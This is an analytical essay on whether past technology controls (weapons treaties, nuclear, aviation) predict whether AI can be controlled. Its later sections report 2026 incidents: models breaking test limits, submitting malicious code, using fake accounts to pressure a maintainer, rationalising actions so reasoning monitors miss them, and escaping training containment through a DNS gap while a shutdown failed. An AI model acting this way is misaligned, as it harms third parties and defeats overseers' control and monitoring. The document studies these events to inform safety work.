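The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, make or store germs for use as weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons program. From about 1973 it built up a network of supposedly civilian institutes, Biopreparat, which worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole program employed tens of thousands of people.

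In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found that plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Meselson then led a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip extending about four kilometers downwind of the laboratory. Animals had died along the same line much farther out, and tainted meat would not explain why the deaths lay downwind.

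Outsiders had needed thirteen years to establish what had happened, even though people had died in a large city and American intelligence had suspected the truth from the start. A uranium enrichment plant is hard to mistake for anything else, but germs for weapons can be grown in the same tanks as vaccines. Negotiators drafted an inspection system for the convention in the 1990s, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of honest companies.

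Even so, hardly anyone has used biological weapons in war since 1945. Sandberg credits a strong taboo. But germs also act slowly, and they can infect the army that releases them, so generals may never have wanted them much. It is hard to rely on the taboo alone, since the Soviet government broke the ban on a huge scale while publicly supporting it.

### Chemical weapons, a ban with inspectors

After the gas attacks of the First World War, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons, though not their possession. The major powers largely obeyed it when fighting each other in the Second World War. Summerscales credits the stigma that the protocol created, but the pattern of violations suggests that fear of retaliation mattered more. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens in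 the 1980s. The victims had little or no gas to retaliate with. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, have not been used against countries without them since 1945.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors watch. Members declared more than 72,000 tonnes, and the United States destroyed the last of it in Kentucky in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. No other treaty has eliminated all declared stocks of a class of weapons of mass destruction under inspection.

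Inspectors can confirm that a country has destroyed the chemical weapons it declared, but they have much more trouble finding any it kept. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In April 2017 its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, killing more than 80 people. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017, and the following year its operatives used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury.

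### Blinding lasers and landmines

In October 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Several countries had been working on such weapons, but no army was known to have used them in battle. The International Committee of the Red Cross said this was the first time a weapon had been banned before its use on the battlefield since the ban on exploding bullets in 1868.

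The ban has held so far, though it may not have prevented much. Sandberg notes that interest in these weapons seems low. An army that can aim a laser at a soldier's eyes can usually aim a rifle at him too. The ban also allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily, which some armies want. Similarly, in 1977 governments banned the use of large-scale changes to the weather as a weapon. Nearly fifty years later, nobody has a way to do this that would be useful in war.

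Landmines were different because armies had used them for generations and found them useful. In 1997 governments agreed to ban mines that people set off by stepping on them, mainly because they keep killing civilians long after a war ends. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Members have destroyed over 55 million mines.

Then Russia invaded Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and all said they might need mines to defend themselves. Ukraine, which can't legally withdraw during a war, announced it was suspending its membership.

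The five countries kept the ban until they no longer felt safe, then left openly, giving the required six months' notice. Mines are cheap and simple, so a country that has destroyed its stock can replace it fairly soon. South Africa would need much longer to rebuild its nuclear bombs, so its decision to give them up is harder to reverse.

### Technologies that people left alone

People have also held back from inventions that no treaty forbids. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarizes three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, one of the project's researchers.

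*Geoengineering.* Spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere could offset some global warming. AI Impacts puts the benefit at $1–10 trillion a year and the cost at about a thousandth of that. Climate scientists treated the subject as taboo until 2006, when the ozone chemist Paul Crutzen published an essay in favor of studying it. The number of papers then grew more than twentyfold in two years. Campaigners have still stopped several outdoor experiments, partly on the grounds that nobody has shown the method to be safe, although its safety is difficult to test without experiments.

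Italy voted against nuclear power after Chernobyl, and Germany decided to phase it out after Fukushima. In the United States, safety rules have made plants ten times as expensive to build, according to AI Impacts. A technology's cost normally falls by a constant fraction each time total production doubles. If it fell by a fifth each time, for example, five doublings would cut it to about a third. Countries that stopped building plants gave up these savings, so nuclear power stayed expensive, which was another reason not to build it.

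In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. These trials might have brought forward the COVID-19 vaccines by more than a month, but the first one for COVID-19 took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines on the usual evidence. Ethics boards take the blame if a volunteer dies but get little credit for lives saved by a faster vaccine, so they have good reason to refuse.

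These cases show that social norms and cautious officials can hold back very valuable things. AI Impacts itself gives the main reason for doubt, which is that the decision-makers might not have gained much by deciding differently. A vaccine company could already sell every dose it made, and no single company could charge the world for a cooler climate. That would have made restraint easier, because most of the benefit would have gone to others.

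The cases also don't show that people hold back from the right technologies. Coal smoke kills far more people than nuclear power does, so holding back from nuclear power probably led to more deaths.

Maas's much longer list includes an American plan to scatter radioactive dust, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He argues that people underestimate restraint because a weapon nobody built leaves few traces, and because they later assume the weapon could never have worked.

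This is a fair warning, but it is just as easy to mistake an abandoned project for an act of restraint. Nobody needs a bomb that size when a much smaller one can destroy any city, so dropping the idea took little restraint. Maas accepts that the motives are often hard to separate. In his account, some projects ended because of cost or doubts that they would work, others because of bureaucratic infighting, and only a few because of real concern about the risks.

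### Whether everything possible gets built

Many people think that restraint can only delay dangerous technologies. Sandberg discusses the strongest version of this view, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *technology completion conjecture*. It holds that, unless science and technology effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important capability that any possible technology could provide. For instance, Charles Babbage designed mechanical computers in the 19th century, and engineers completed one of his calculating engines in 1991.

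One item on Maas's list supports the conjecture. In the 1960s the United States worked on a nuclear-powered cruise missile and then gave it up, but in October 2025 Russia tested one, the Burevestnik, which it says flew 14,000 kilometers.

A simple calculation shows how this happens. Suppose each government able to build some weapon has a 1% chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others. With k such governments, the chance that nobody has built it after t years is:

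0.99^(kt)

If only one government could build the weapon, the chance that nobody has built it falls to a half after 69 years. With five governments this takes 14 years, and with fifty about 17 months. If each government's yearly chance of building the weapon never changes, somebody will eventually build it, but how long that takes depends greatly on how many governments could.

The yearly chance can change. If it starts at 1% and halves every ten years because people lose interest, the chance that a given government ever builds the weapon is only about 14%. This may have happened with weather weapons. But the chance rises if the technology gets cheaper or a rival seems to be working on it. Real governments also watch each other closely, so their decisions aren't independent.

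The historical record can't refute the conjecture, because the conjecture sets no deadline. An invention that nobody has built might still appear in a thousand years. The conjecture is also about what people are able to do, while the bans on chemical weapons and landmines restrict what they own and use. Chemists still know how to make sarin, but most of the world's stock is gone. So controls can be useful even if the conjecture is true. A delay of sixty years can also help a great deal, especially if people use it to prepare.

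### Which conditions go with success

Sandberg concludes that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, visible installations, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can make the thing cheaply in small places. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the export of strong encryption, and the software spread anyway because anyone could copy it. The weapons in this section allow a rough comparison:

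| | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical | Blinding lasers | Landmines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce materials | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Visible facilities | Mostly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Low military value | No | Probably | Fairly, against a prepared army | Yes | No |
| Inspection | Yes, except in the armed states | No | Yes | No | No; members report on themselves |
| Few capable actors | Yes, at first | No | No | At first | No |
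| Result so far | Nine armed states, no use in war since 1945 | One vast secret program, very little use | Declared stocks destroyed, some use | No known use in battle | Wide ban, now losing members |

Low military value alone seems to be enough for a ban to hold, since the ban on blinding lasers has held with little else in its favor. When a weapon is valuable, scarce materials and visible facilities appear to matter most, because they give other countries time to notice and object. Landmines are useful, cheap and easy to make, and the ban on them is the one that members are now leaving.

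This table can't show how much each condition contributes, because five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways and there are only five cases. The conditions also affect one another. Governments may have accepted chemical inspectors because they no longer thought gas worth keeping, in which case inspection was partly a result of restraint. Nuclear weapons need scarce materials, which is also why few countries could make them at first.

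Biological and chemical weapons offer the closest thing to a fair test of inspections. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of both, and both carry a strong stigma, but only the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention by running a weapons program with tens of thousands of staff. Russia broke the chemical treaty by keeping a nerve agent that it could use for assassinations, but it also destroyed about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons in front of inspectors. Inspections probably explain some of that difference, although the Soviet Union had also collapsed by then, and Russia in the 1990s was poorer and friendlier to the West.

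## What the record does and does not show about AI

Reactors, refrigerants, airliners and landmines have turned out so differently that anyone can find a past case to support almost any forecast about AI. People who appeal to history usually go further and argue that the record as a whole supports one forecast.

### The two inferences

The pessimistic inference is:

1. Nobody has ever fully controlled a technology.
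2. AI is a technology.
3. So nobody will fully control AI.

The optimistic inference is:

1. People have survived every dangerous technology so far and reduced its harm.
2. AI is similar to those technologies.
3. So people will survive AI and reduce its harm.

The pessimist's argument that AI will not be fully controlled is hard to dispute, but it shows very little about whether AI will be disastrous. Full control allows no exceptions, so even kitchen knives and lifts are not fully controlled, and people use both every day. To predict disaster, a pessimist has to add that a single serious failure of AI could be impossible to recover from. No past case can establish this, because humanity recovered from all of them.

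The optimist reaches a more useful conclusion, but from shakier premises. People have survived, made flying much safer, and stopped nearly all production of the gases that destroy ozone. They took about a century to restrict asbestos, and people are still dying from it. They have cut the number of nuclear warheads, but nobody knows how likely a nuclear war is in any given year. So people have reduced the harm from many technologies, but it is doubtful that they have done so for some of the worst. The optimist's argument depends mostly on the claim that AI is similar to these technologies, and whether that is true depends on which technologies and which similarities one has in mind.

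### Choosing the reference class

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule in the 18th century that shows how much the choice of past cases matters. Suppose something has happened in none of n cases, and someone began with no opinion about how common it is. The chance that it will happen in the next case is then:

1/(n + 2)

Here is the rule applied to the chance that a new technology will wipe out humanity, with rough counts for illustration:

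| Reference class | Past cases | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Inventions of every kind | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Weapons that could kill millions within weeks | 2 (nuclear and biological) | 1 in 4 |
| Machines more capable than people at nearly everything | 0 | 1 in 2 |

AI could reasonably go in the first row, and future AI might belong in all three. The estimates for the three classes differ by a factor of 50,000, although nobody disputes the history behind any of them. The bottom row's estimate of one half isn't based on any evidence, since the rule gives that number for anything nobody has tried.

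A narrower class of technologies contains cases that are more like AI, but fewer of them. Choosing how narrow to make the class requires an argument about which features make a technology dangerous, because there is no formula for weighing similarity against the number of cases. Once someone has that argument, the count of past cases adds little.

### Famous disasters and surviving historians

The cases people remember are also a biased sample. Chernobyl, thalidomide and the Comet are famous because they went wrong. Suppose 1,000 technologies came into wide use and 20 of them caused a disaster. Someone who read about those 20 and 20 uneventful ones would conclude that half of all technologies end in disaster, when the true share is 2%.

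This bias makes the record less reliable on how often things go wrong than on how they go wrong. The Comet shows that a safety test can hide the fault it was meant to find, but it is poor evidence of how often new machines fail. Other gaps make the record look better than it is. Lead from car exhausts harmed people for decades before anyone could prove it, and some product on sale today may be causing harm that no one can yet prove.

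A stranger bias comes from the fact that only survivors can look back. Suppose humanity has invented five technologies that might have destroyed it, each with a chance q of doing so. The chance of surviving all five is:

(1 − q)⁵

Humanity's chance of surviving all the technologies is 99.5% if q, the chance that each one destroys humanity, is 0.1%, and about 17% if q is 30%. An astronomer on another planet who saw that humanity had survived could take this as evidence that the technologies were fairly safe, since survival is about six times as likely with the lower q. A historian on Earth would find that humanity survived whether q was 0.1% or 30%, because only survivors can check. The same problem weakened the safety argument for the RHIC collider.

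Some people think survivors can still learn something from having survived. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and finds that they all missed. The prisoner could not have observed anything else, but would be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Philosophers have not agreed on which view fits the history of technology better.

Unlike extinction, smaller disasters leave survivors to record them, and no single technological disaster has come close to killing a tenth of humanity. This is evidence for optimism about technologies whose accidents come in all sizes, since those would normally cause several large disasters before one that caused extinction. It is much weaker evidence about a technology that would either work or kill everybody.

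### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. So far people have drawn many white balls, some grey ones and no black one. Bostrom credits the absence of a black ball mostly to luck, and points out that nobody knows how to un-invent a technology.

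Suppose inventions are balls drawn from an urn, and one in a thousand is black, meaning it causes disaster. The chance of drawing at least one black ball is about 10% after 100 draws and 63% after 1,000. A long run of harmless inventions therefore does not guarantee that later ones will be harmless, even if the odds on each draw stay the same. The calculation does not show that the urn contains a black ball or that AI is one.

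Bostrom's urn image is misleading in one respect, because people don't always draw blindly. Biologists recognized that mirror bacteria might be a black ball, warned against creating them, and have so far not done so. How dangerous an invention is also depends partly on the society that makes it. Bostrom's phrase "by default" refers to a world in which governments can't reliably stop individuals or each other from doing terrible things. A world with much stronger policing could survive some inventions that would ruin this one, so Bostrom takes global surveillance seriously, though many people would consider it a mix of benefit and harm at best.

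### Whether control is impossible in principle

Yampolskiy relies on more than past failures. In *On Controllability of AI* he concentrates on what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and tries to show that no method could control it. He thinks the best anyone can hope for is "Safer AI".

Part of his argument is about the burden of proof. Computer scientists usually check whether a problem is solvable before spending years on it, and he finds no published proof that controlling AI is possible, even in principle. That is a fair complaint about research priorities, but the lack of a proof does not show that the problem is unsolvable, and engineers have built most useful machines without first proving that they could.

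The paper quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is at least as worried about AI as Yampolskiy. Yudkowsky points out that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anybody will ever think of, so one working design would refute it. When he calls something impossible himself, he means "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy wants to establish that safe AI is impossible in the stronger, mathematical sense.

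One of his arguments is a paradox. Suppose someone gives a perfectly obedient machine the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has obeyed, so no machine can obey every order. The reasoning is valid, but a machine that failed only on this order would not worry anyone.

A more serious argument comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used this in 2021 to argue that nobody can build a perfect detector of harmful programs:

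1. Take any program P, and write a new program that runs P and then does something harmful.
2. If P itself is harmless, the new program does harm exactly when P stops.
3. So a perfect detector of harm could tell whether any harmless program stops, which would give a solution to Turing's problem.
4. Turing proved that there is no such solution, so there is no perfect detector.

The theorem rules out a detector that is right about every possible program. It doesn't stop engineers from choosing programs they can check and refusing to run the rest, as Yampolskiy accepts for tic-tac-toe. This is difficult in practice because companies train large neural networks without designing them to be checkable. The theorem counts against full control, which was already unattainable, but it doesn't determine how small a risk people could achieve and demonstrate.

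Yampolskiy also divides methods of controlling AI into two groups. *Capability control* limits what a system can do, by confining it to a restricted environment or adding an off switch. *Motivational control* means designing it not to try to cause harm. He says that experts generally regard capability control as temporary at best, because a sufficiently capable system would find a way around it. If so, success depends on the system's motivation, which people can judge only by looking inside the system or watching what it does.

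### How similar AI is to earlier technologies

In *Won’t AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, argue that the precedents apply only narrowly, and list ten ways in which superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons. They don't claim that history shows AI to be uncontrollable.

Most of the differences between nuclear weapons and AI concern the technology. Nuclear weapons aren't smarter than people, don't copy or improve themselves, and don't make plans. Physicists understand them well. Building one bomb doesn't let anybody deploy 100,000 more a week later. Soares and Yudkowsky add that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. People also treat nuclear weapons differently. Investors don't pay companies to multiply the world's supply tenfold every year, physicists agree that the bombs kill, and world leaders work hard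 to avoid using them.

They also see two ways in which AI might be easier. People could in principle choose how an AI thinks, unlike the physics of uranium, although nobody yet understands enough to do so. AI could also help with the research, but Soares and Yudkowsky expect little from this because people have no good way to check whether a proposed solution works. Above all, they think humanity gets one attempt at superintelligence, whereas the rest of the world can learn from a reactor explosion.

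The list fits superintelligence well but is a weaker guide to present systems, which are not smarter than humanity. It also leaves out a difference that favors AI. Armies build nuclear weapons to destroy things, while AI companies mostly sell products meant to help people, so their customers punish them when a product misbehaves. The political contrast has also softened. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has backed a call from his rival at Anthropic, Dario Amodei, to slow development until safeguards catch up.

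The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-developed case that AI resembles earlier technologies in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They argue that AI will change society over decades, even if the research moves fast, because a new method has to become a product and people then have to reorganize their work around it. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned their factories around production lines. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years because each step had to be safe before the next. Delays like these give people time to notice problems and write rules.

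Narayanan and Kapoor think this is the most likely course but aren't certain of it, and they don't try to predict what would come after the world they describe. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, so they and Soares and Yudkowsky are partly talking about different machines. They disagree more sharply about what to do. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do real damage if AI turns out to be a normal technology, while Soares and Yudkowsky think that treating it as one could be fatal if it isn't.

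The two camps have also answered each other. In July 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander replied to the essay in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing among other things that people were already using chatbots in high-stakes work such as medicine without waiting for institutions to approve. Narayanan and Kapoor explained later that year that by "normal" they did not mean mundane or predictable. In November 2025 they published a joint article in the magazine Asterisk with several of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development runs out of control within a few years. They agreed that AI would probably behave like a normal technology until someone built a much stronger kind, which would not be normal at all, and that nobody had yet solved the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. They still disagreed about how soon the stronger kind might arrive.

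Several of the best-known AI incidents of 2026 happened while companies or governments were still training or testing models. These incidents cast doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, in the original essay, that the risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it rather than when companies develop it. If that claim were right, the speed of research would be fairly unimportant. The incidents did little damage, so slow adoption may still protect people from most harm, but it offers less protection from a system that causes trouble before anybody adopts it.

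Nuclear history can offer useful lessons for AI even though the two technologies differ. Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw such lessons. Critics of the comparison object that AI has far more uses than a bomb, is harder to detect, changes faster, and comes largely from private companies. Hatz replies that many of the works don't depend on a close resemblance. For example, one argues that developers can't count on secrecy to keep rivals behind them while they put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful AI, because spies took the main ideas even from Los Alamos. Others propose controlling advanced computer chips as governments control uranium. The comparison is also useful when it shows that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

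Gibbons sees an underrated similarity between nuclear weapons and AI in how much one person can decide. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can more or less decide alone to release a powerful model. But Gibbons also notes that a launch kills people within the hour, while a released model does its harm later and through other people, some of whom will misuse it. A government that worried only about a reckless decision-maker would miss most of the danger from a released model.

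This suggests comparing technologies one feature at a time. Six features matter most for the cases in the historical record: whether people understand the mechanism, whether they know the triggers, whether the technology can work against its operators, how easily copies of it can spread, whether anyone can stop or recall it, and whether small failures come before large ones.

### Working against the operators

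No reactor or airliner has ever looked for a way around its safeguards. Bacteria can get around antibiotics by evolving resistance, but they don't plan it.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise in which several models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The institute deliberately left the internet connection on, and the models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's model Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. UK AISI counted ten such runs out of 122 across all models, so the other models accounted for one in 79 runs.

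In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The model was still trying to complete the task its operators had set, but it broke their limits and opened fake accounts to do so. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model often wrote in its reasoning that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave bad grounds for this. For instance, it inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, but a human who uses such tools would have the same file.

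This kind of reasoning matters for oversight because companies often have a second program read a model's written reasoning and flag it if it looks suspicious. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably have missed the misbehavior in its own earlier incidents, because the reasoning made the actions look acceptable.

AI agents have deceived people and got around restrictions, and nothing else in the record has done both. This evidence favors the pessimists, but optimists can fairly reply that the agents' safeguards were switched off and that a human hacker could have done everything the agents did.

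### The mechanism and its triggers

Fermi's team could manage the danger of the first reactor partly because it understood how a chain reaction works. Researchers mostly don't understand how AI models work. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the home page of the company's research into the insides of its models, states that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

Interpretability researchers once hoped to take a neural network apart and explain every piece. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has shifted toward work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Smith and colleagues described a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Lindsey explains the hurry by noting that stronger models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written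 reasoning may catch fewer problems.

Researchers have also made progress. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool that translates a model's internal activity into English. At any moment, that activity is a long list of numbers. One part of the tool turns the list into a description, and another tries to rebuild the list from the description alone. Training rewards both parts for an accurate rebuild, so the description has to carry real information. When Anthropic tried the tool on one of its models before release, it found cases where the model appeared to recognize a test without saying so. But the training doesn't directly reward honest or understandable descriptions, so researchers have to check them by other means.

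The interpretability company Goodfire is more hopeful. It found that switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activity in a model made its predictions only 2.9% worse, which suggests that only a small part of the network matters at any moment. In reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the work but notes that nobody outside the big companies can tell whether it applies to those companies' unpublished designs.

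People know even less about triggers. OpenAI has set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence in August 2026 that the company's upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking. These thresholds measure how much damage a model could do, but not what would trigger it.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought its victims were simulated. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack and added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet.

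With about four such facts, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Even with sixteen, it attacked every time. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other six models in the comparison also often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would hurt real people. So the obvious trigger was at most part of the cause, and asking a model whether an action was right was a poor way to predict whether it would take that action.

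Opus 5.5, the one model that did better, also mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it might be in a test, and the investigators think this may explain part of its good behavior. A measurement is of little use if testing changes the thing being measured, as happened in de Havilland's tests of the Comet.

OpenAI wants to write *safety cases* for training its models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) acknowledges that it will be hard to make these as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability. A company that knew the threshold for danger and could measure its distance from it would not have this difficulty. AI companies have neither advantage, which favors the pessimists, although Fermi's team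 had only a rough idea of its reactor's threshold when it began to build.

### Copying and stopping

A trained model is a file of numbers, so anyone with the file and enough computers can run as many copies as they like. Some companies publish these files, which makes the models *open-weight*. Others keep the files on their own servers and let customers use the models remotely. By late 2026, the best open-weight models were roughly three months behind the best models that companies offered the public on their own servers.

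If that gap holds, any protection that depends on a company monitoring its customers will last about three months, until people can download a comparable model and run it unmonitored. The gap is an average over many kinds of task, and it may be longer for some dangerous skills. Governments faced this problem with encryption software in the 1990s and failed to stop its spread.

Building a new top model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. In that respect AI resembles nuclear weapons more than encryption software. Controls on AI therefore have the best chance of working before anybody publishes the model's file.

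A company can, in principle, switch off a model that runs on its own servers. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model was in training, supposedly cut off from the internet. It found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that looks up the addresses of websites, and used the gap to contact an outside chatbot for help with a question. According to TechSpot, an alert went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

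Two and a half hours was harmless here, but it might not be with a different system. Suppose a program and each of its copies could make one new copy on another computer every ten minutes. After two and a half hours, or 15 doublings, there would be 32,768 copies.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) announced new safeguards for each stage from training to release. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, training now takes place offline, a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is a large improvement, but the 35 seconds start only after the order. In September, noticing and acknowledging the problem took up to 18 minutes, about thirty times as long.

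Nobody can switch off or recall a model that people have already downloaded. The evidence therefore favors the optimists for models on a company's servers and the pessimists for models that anyone can copy.

### Learning from small failures

Airlines became safe by investigating small accidents and sharing what they learned. AI companies had many small failures in 2026 and have begun to do something similar.

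At the end of July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, after a mistake in an outside company's setup connected them to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes to the company's containment and monitoring, and new practices for the outside firms that test its models. Anthropic also gave METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, wide access to its records and staff to investigate. UK AISI contained its own incident about an hour after discovering it and published a report within weeks. After the September escape, OpenAI paused training of its strongest models and decided to restart the run from the beginning.

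Some of the causes were ordinary. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that the incidents had different origins, but in every case nobody was monitoring the tests. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. This supports the optimists' view, because companies can add monitoring without a scientific breakthrough.

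Other details look less like aviation. Anthropic traced its incidents partly to two tendencies in its models, making up excuses and doing harm to finish a narrow task. It had already described both in public documents, so this comes close to ignoring a known problem. TechSpot also reports that one of OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June, and that the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached any patient's records. OpenAI had also paused some training to tighten its security after the break-in at Hugging Face, but this didn't prevent the September escape a month later.

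Optimists and pessimists can accept all these facts and still disagree about what comes next. Learning from small failures works if the next system fails in roughly the same ways as the last. Aircraft designs change slowly enough for this, but AI models become much more capable within months. A larger version of a familiar machine can also have a problem that never appeared in the smaller ones, as happened with the reactor at Hanford. Soares and Yudkowsky expect the decisive failure to be of a new kind, in a system too powerful for anyone to correct afterwards. If they are wrong, the incidents of 2026 are the sort of warning that made flying safe.

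### AI beside four earlier technologies

| | Power reactor | Airliner | Dangerous microbe | CFCs | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism understood | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Not until 1974 | In small part |
| Known triggers | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Not at first | Hardly any |
| Can work against its operators | No | No | Evolves, but doesn't plan | No | Yes, in tests and training |
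| Easy to copy | No | No | Yes, it copies itself | Only in chemical plants | A finished model, yes; a new one, no |
| Can be stopped or recalled | Usually | Yes, by grounding | Rarely, once it spreads | Production, yes; the gas lasts a century | On company servers, usually; once downloaded, no |
| Small failures come first | Often | Yes, many | Sometimes | No, the damage built up unseen | Yes, so far |

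The closest match to AI is the dangerous microbe, which also spreads in copies, adapts to what people do to it and is very hard to call back. AI isn't very like a nuclear reactor, and it is least like the airliner, the optimists' best example, although both AI and airliners produce a useful supply of small failures.

The comparison with microbes doesn't settle whether AI can be controlled, because people contained the laboratory escapes of SARS but not the influenza of 1977. Comparing a different list of features would also give a different match. For instance, the strongest AI models need buildings full of expensive computers that their owners can shut off, while a microbe needs only a host.
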